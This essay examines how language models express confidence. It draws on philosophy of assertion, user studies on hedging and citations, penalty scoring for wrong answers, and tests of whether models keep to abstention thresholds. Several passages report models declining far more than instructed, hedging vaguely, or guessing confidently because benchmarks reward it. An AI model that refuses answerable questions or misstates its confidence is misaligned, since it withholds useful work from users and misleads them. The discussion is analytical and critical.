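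Two models might each be 90% confident that a treaty dates from 1887, one because it read the date from a faded scan on which the last digit could be a 1, and the other because nine in ten treaties of that kind date from 1887. Both are being honest. Their answers are equally good on the threshold view, but on the other accounts the answer based on the scan is better, and the user can't tell from the number alone which one they have. A few more words, such as "the last digit is hard to read", would fix this.

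A percentage conveys the strength of the evidence more honestly than a flat answer does, but it is no more informative about the kind of evidence. It can also mislead. An exact figure looks like a measurement, but the model may produce "90%" because people often write that number after a date. Stating a probability is sometimes absurd. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues give the example "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th", where "I don't know" would be more useful.

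The best argument for stating confidence as a number is that users have different amounts at stake. Someone filing a document needs much less confidence in an answer than someone taking a painkiller with heart medicine. A model that either answers without qualification or declines has to apply the same cutoff to both. A number lets each user apply their own cutoff, if they can trust the number.

### Norms of assertion

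*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lists several rules philosophers have proposed for when a speaker may flatly assert something. The truth rule requires the claim to be true. The warrant rule requires the speaker to have good enough grounds for it. The knowledge rule, associated with Timothy Williamson, requires the speaker to know it, and a weaker version requires only that the speaker rationally believe that they know it.

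Lotteries give one reason to take the knowledge rule seriously. If a friend tells a ticket holder "Your ticket lost" and then admits to relying only on the odds, the ticket holder can fairly complain, even if the ticket did lose, because the friend spoke as if they had seen the result. "Your ticket almost certainly lost" would have been fine.

The two users who asked one model about two obscure treaties got one right year and one wrong one, on equally good grounds. The truth rule permits the right answer and forbids the wrong one, but it would also permit a lucky guess. The knowledge rule forbids both the wrong answer and the lucky guess. The warrant rule treats the two users' answers alike. A developer can implement only rules of this last kind, because a system can't separate true answers from false ones when the evidence available to it supports them equally well. It can only use signs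 such as whether a search found the date or whether repeated answers agree. So a developer who wanted a model to say only what it knows would have to train it to state a claim without hedging only when the available evidence makes it reasonable to think that it knows.

Some philosophers deny that these rules apply to models. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's argument that an agent can make assertions only if others can sanction it for breaking the rules. They see little reason to think current chatbots meet this condition. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that this may not matter much to the listener. Even if we call a model's output "quasi-assertion", it may still pass on knowledge if an earlier state carrying the information reliably caused it.

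That seems right, and it also distinguishes a recalled date from an invented one. Users will read an unhedged sentence from a model as they would read one from a person, whatever we call the output. The rules therefore make sense as a standard for designers, even if a model can't break them.

### What wording does to readers

Careful wording helps only if readers pay attention to it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 25 people saw 106 trivia questions, each with only the opening words of a reply from an AI system called Marvin, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the reply. In further experiments, each with 25 new participants, people learned during the task how Marvin performed. In one, five of the first twenty replies were wrong but worded confidently, as in "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville". In another, five were right but worded hesitantly. The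 paper found that people relied heavily on replies whether or not these expressed certainty, and that the human ratings developers use in post-training were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. This bias may help explain why models hedge so little.

A larger experiment had more encouraging results. In 2024 the computer scientist Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Perhaps the impersonal phrases gave people less reason to doubt the system because they sounded like remarks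 about medicine.

Hedges help most when they appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's internal probability, so that an explanation began with "I am not sure" only when that probability was low. Readers then judged the model's accuracy more correctly and were better at telling which answers to doubt.

Explanations are less clearly helpful. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025, 308 participants), adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the system also gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

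### Citations that support nothing

The benefit of sources depends on what they contain, and people often don't check. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had people ask a commercial chatbot questions, then showed them its answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

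Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They may have discovered that the citations were useless, but they also chose whether to check, and those who already distrusted an answer had more reason to do so. The result for random citations doesn't have this problem. A random link adds no evidence for the answer, so any trust it produces is a mistake.

A relevant citation can also mislead. A user who followed Google's link to the April Fool's story about microscopic bees and read only the headline would have been more convinced of the claim. Courts deal with a similar problem by asking a witness how she knows, not just whether others agree with her.

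On the sensitivity account, a citation passes the test only if the model would have answered differently had the source been different. Developers can test this by changing "1887" to "1888" on a copy of the page and asking again. If the model still answers "1887" and cites the page, its answer did not depend on the page. Users can't run this test, but they can compare the answer with the source, and a developer can make that much quicker by showing the relevant line of the gazette beside the link.

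### A penalty for wrong answers

Models will keep guessing as long as developers choose between them using tests that reward guessing. In a preprint, Kalai and colleagues therefore propose adding an instruction to each test question telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

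If the model's probability of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. At 0.9, nine right answers and one wrong one add up to nothing, so a model that is right exactly 90% of the time gains as much by keeping quiet. The rule has the same form as the one for acting on an answer. A threshold of 0.9 suits a user for whom acting on a wrong answer is nine times as bad as ignoring a right one.

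Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use the term "open rubric" for scoring rules that are stated to the model, including the penalty for wrong answers. No single penalty suits every question, because a wrong capacity limit for an elevator does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. Stating the penalty lets one model adjust to different stakes, as students do when they know how an exam will be marked. Kalai and colleagues want to add such instructions to the popular tests, because separate tests for hallucination have little influence compared with the main leaderboards.

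The usual practice of scoring models by accuracy alone can favor a model that gives far more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and didn't answer the rest. When the instructions said never to decline, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got slightly more right than o4-mini, 21.8% against 20.2%.

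Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple method of reducing hallucinations. A model answers the same question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. This is close to what the safety account recommends, though Kalai and colleagues don't present it that way. The table shows the results for prompts without a rubric. The percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the reported scores.

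| Model | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The method removed between a third and slightly more than two thirds of the errors, but it made every model less accurate by the usual measure, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. With an open rubric, the method raised every model's score. This held even with no penalty, because the instructions were then to pick the better of the model's two answers instead of declining.

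### Do models keep to the threshold?

A scoring rule gives a model an incentive, but not the knowledge it needs to act on that incentive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about an equivalent rule under which, at a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The model also has to estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the threshold.

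Leading models do this only in part. The four in the table declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but without the double check they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept giving wrong answers when the stated penalty for an error was far greater than the reward for being right.

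Small models hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models. At a threshold of 0.75, telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. This increase was a response to the words "I abstain" rather than proper caution about the stakes, because with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the share declined by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

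Moon also gave each model the probability that its answer was right, so the model didn't have to estimate it and only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found more of a connection in the larger Gemma 27B, whose confidence predicted when it would decline to answer. But the model gave that confidence too little weight. An extra percentage point of confidence offset a rise of only about two thirds of a point in the threshold.

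Alternatively, separate software can estimate the probability that an answer is right and withhold the answer if that probability is below a threshold. Raising the threshold then can't lead to more answers. But the estimates have to be good for the questions people actually ask. Moon adjusted them on one set of trivia questions and used them on another. At a threshold of 0.75, the software scored worse than simply offering the model the words "I abstain". A filter set using questions about well-known treaties may likewise fail on questions about obscure ones.

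### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, contains something close to a norm of assertion. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. It should also acknowledge when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and avoid conveying "more or less confidence than it actually has". The rule covers sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay at a user's request doesn't break it.

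The belief rule is a weak norm of assertion, since a badly informed speaker can sincerely believe almost anything. The requirement about confidence constrains assertions more. Both are written as if Claude has beliefs, which philosophers dispute. But a developer can test the second without settling that dispute, by comparing how confident the answers sound with how often they are right.

The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit harm from a model's mistakes (OpenAI 2025). According to Kalai and colleagues, the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague, although three of the four work or have worked at OpenAI. The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should guess, because that depends on how much worse a wrong answer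 is than no answer. If a right answer gains one point, no answer scores zero and a wrong answer loses a tenth of a point, a model should answer whenever it is more than about 9% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses nine points instead, the ranking is the same but the threshold rises to 90%.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further revision on 18 August 2026. It clarified how models should handle questions with false or unsupported premises, such as a question about a treaty renewal that never happened, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

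Neither company's document gives a numerical threshold for ordinary conversation. That is understandable, because users rarely say what is at stake for them, but it leaves each model with an implicit threshold that users can discover only from its behavior.

### The cost of too much hedging

Training a model to doubt everything would prevent nearly every confident error, but its warnings would not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a historian gets a hundred treaty dates from a model, and ninety are right. If all hundred carry the warning "this may be wrong", the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, because it is as likely to accompany a right date as a wrong one. The historian can spend 25 hours checking them all, at 15 minutes each, or ignore the warnings and accept ten wrong dates.

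Now suppose the model puts the warning on only twenty dates, and eight of the ten wrong ones are among them. Then 97.5% of the dates without a warning are right, compared with 60% of those with one. If the historian spends five hours checking the twenty, two errors will remain. The warnings are useful because the other eighty dates don't have them.

Declining too often can also hurt users, depending on what the model would have said. When GPT-5-mini had to answer everything, it got about 6 more questions in a hundred right and 56 more wrong, so users had lost very little when it declined. They lost more with Gemini 3 Pro's double check, which gave up ten right answers in a hundred to avoid nineteen wrong ones. That trade is good only for users who can't spot a wrong answer at a glance. Moon cites an experiment in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions, although it was instructed to answer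 whenever it was more than 10% confident.

Hedging can also mislead people directly. Someone who smells gas and asks whether to switch on the light needs to hear "no", and an answer that begins by saying many factors are relevant could get them killed. Anthropic's document describes deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a form of dishonesty, "epistemic cowardice". The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The model should say that of course they should, without calling the question complex.
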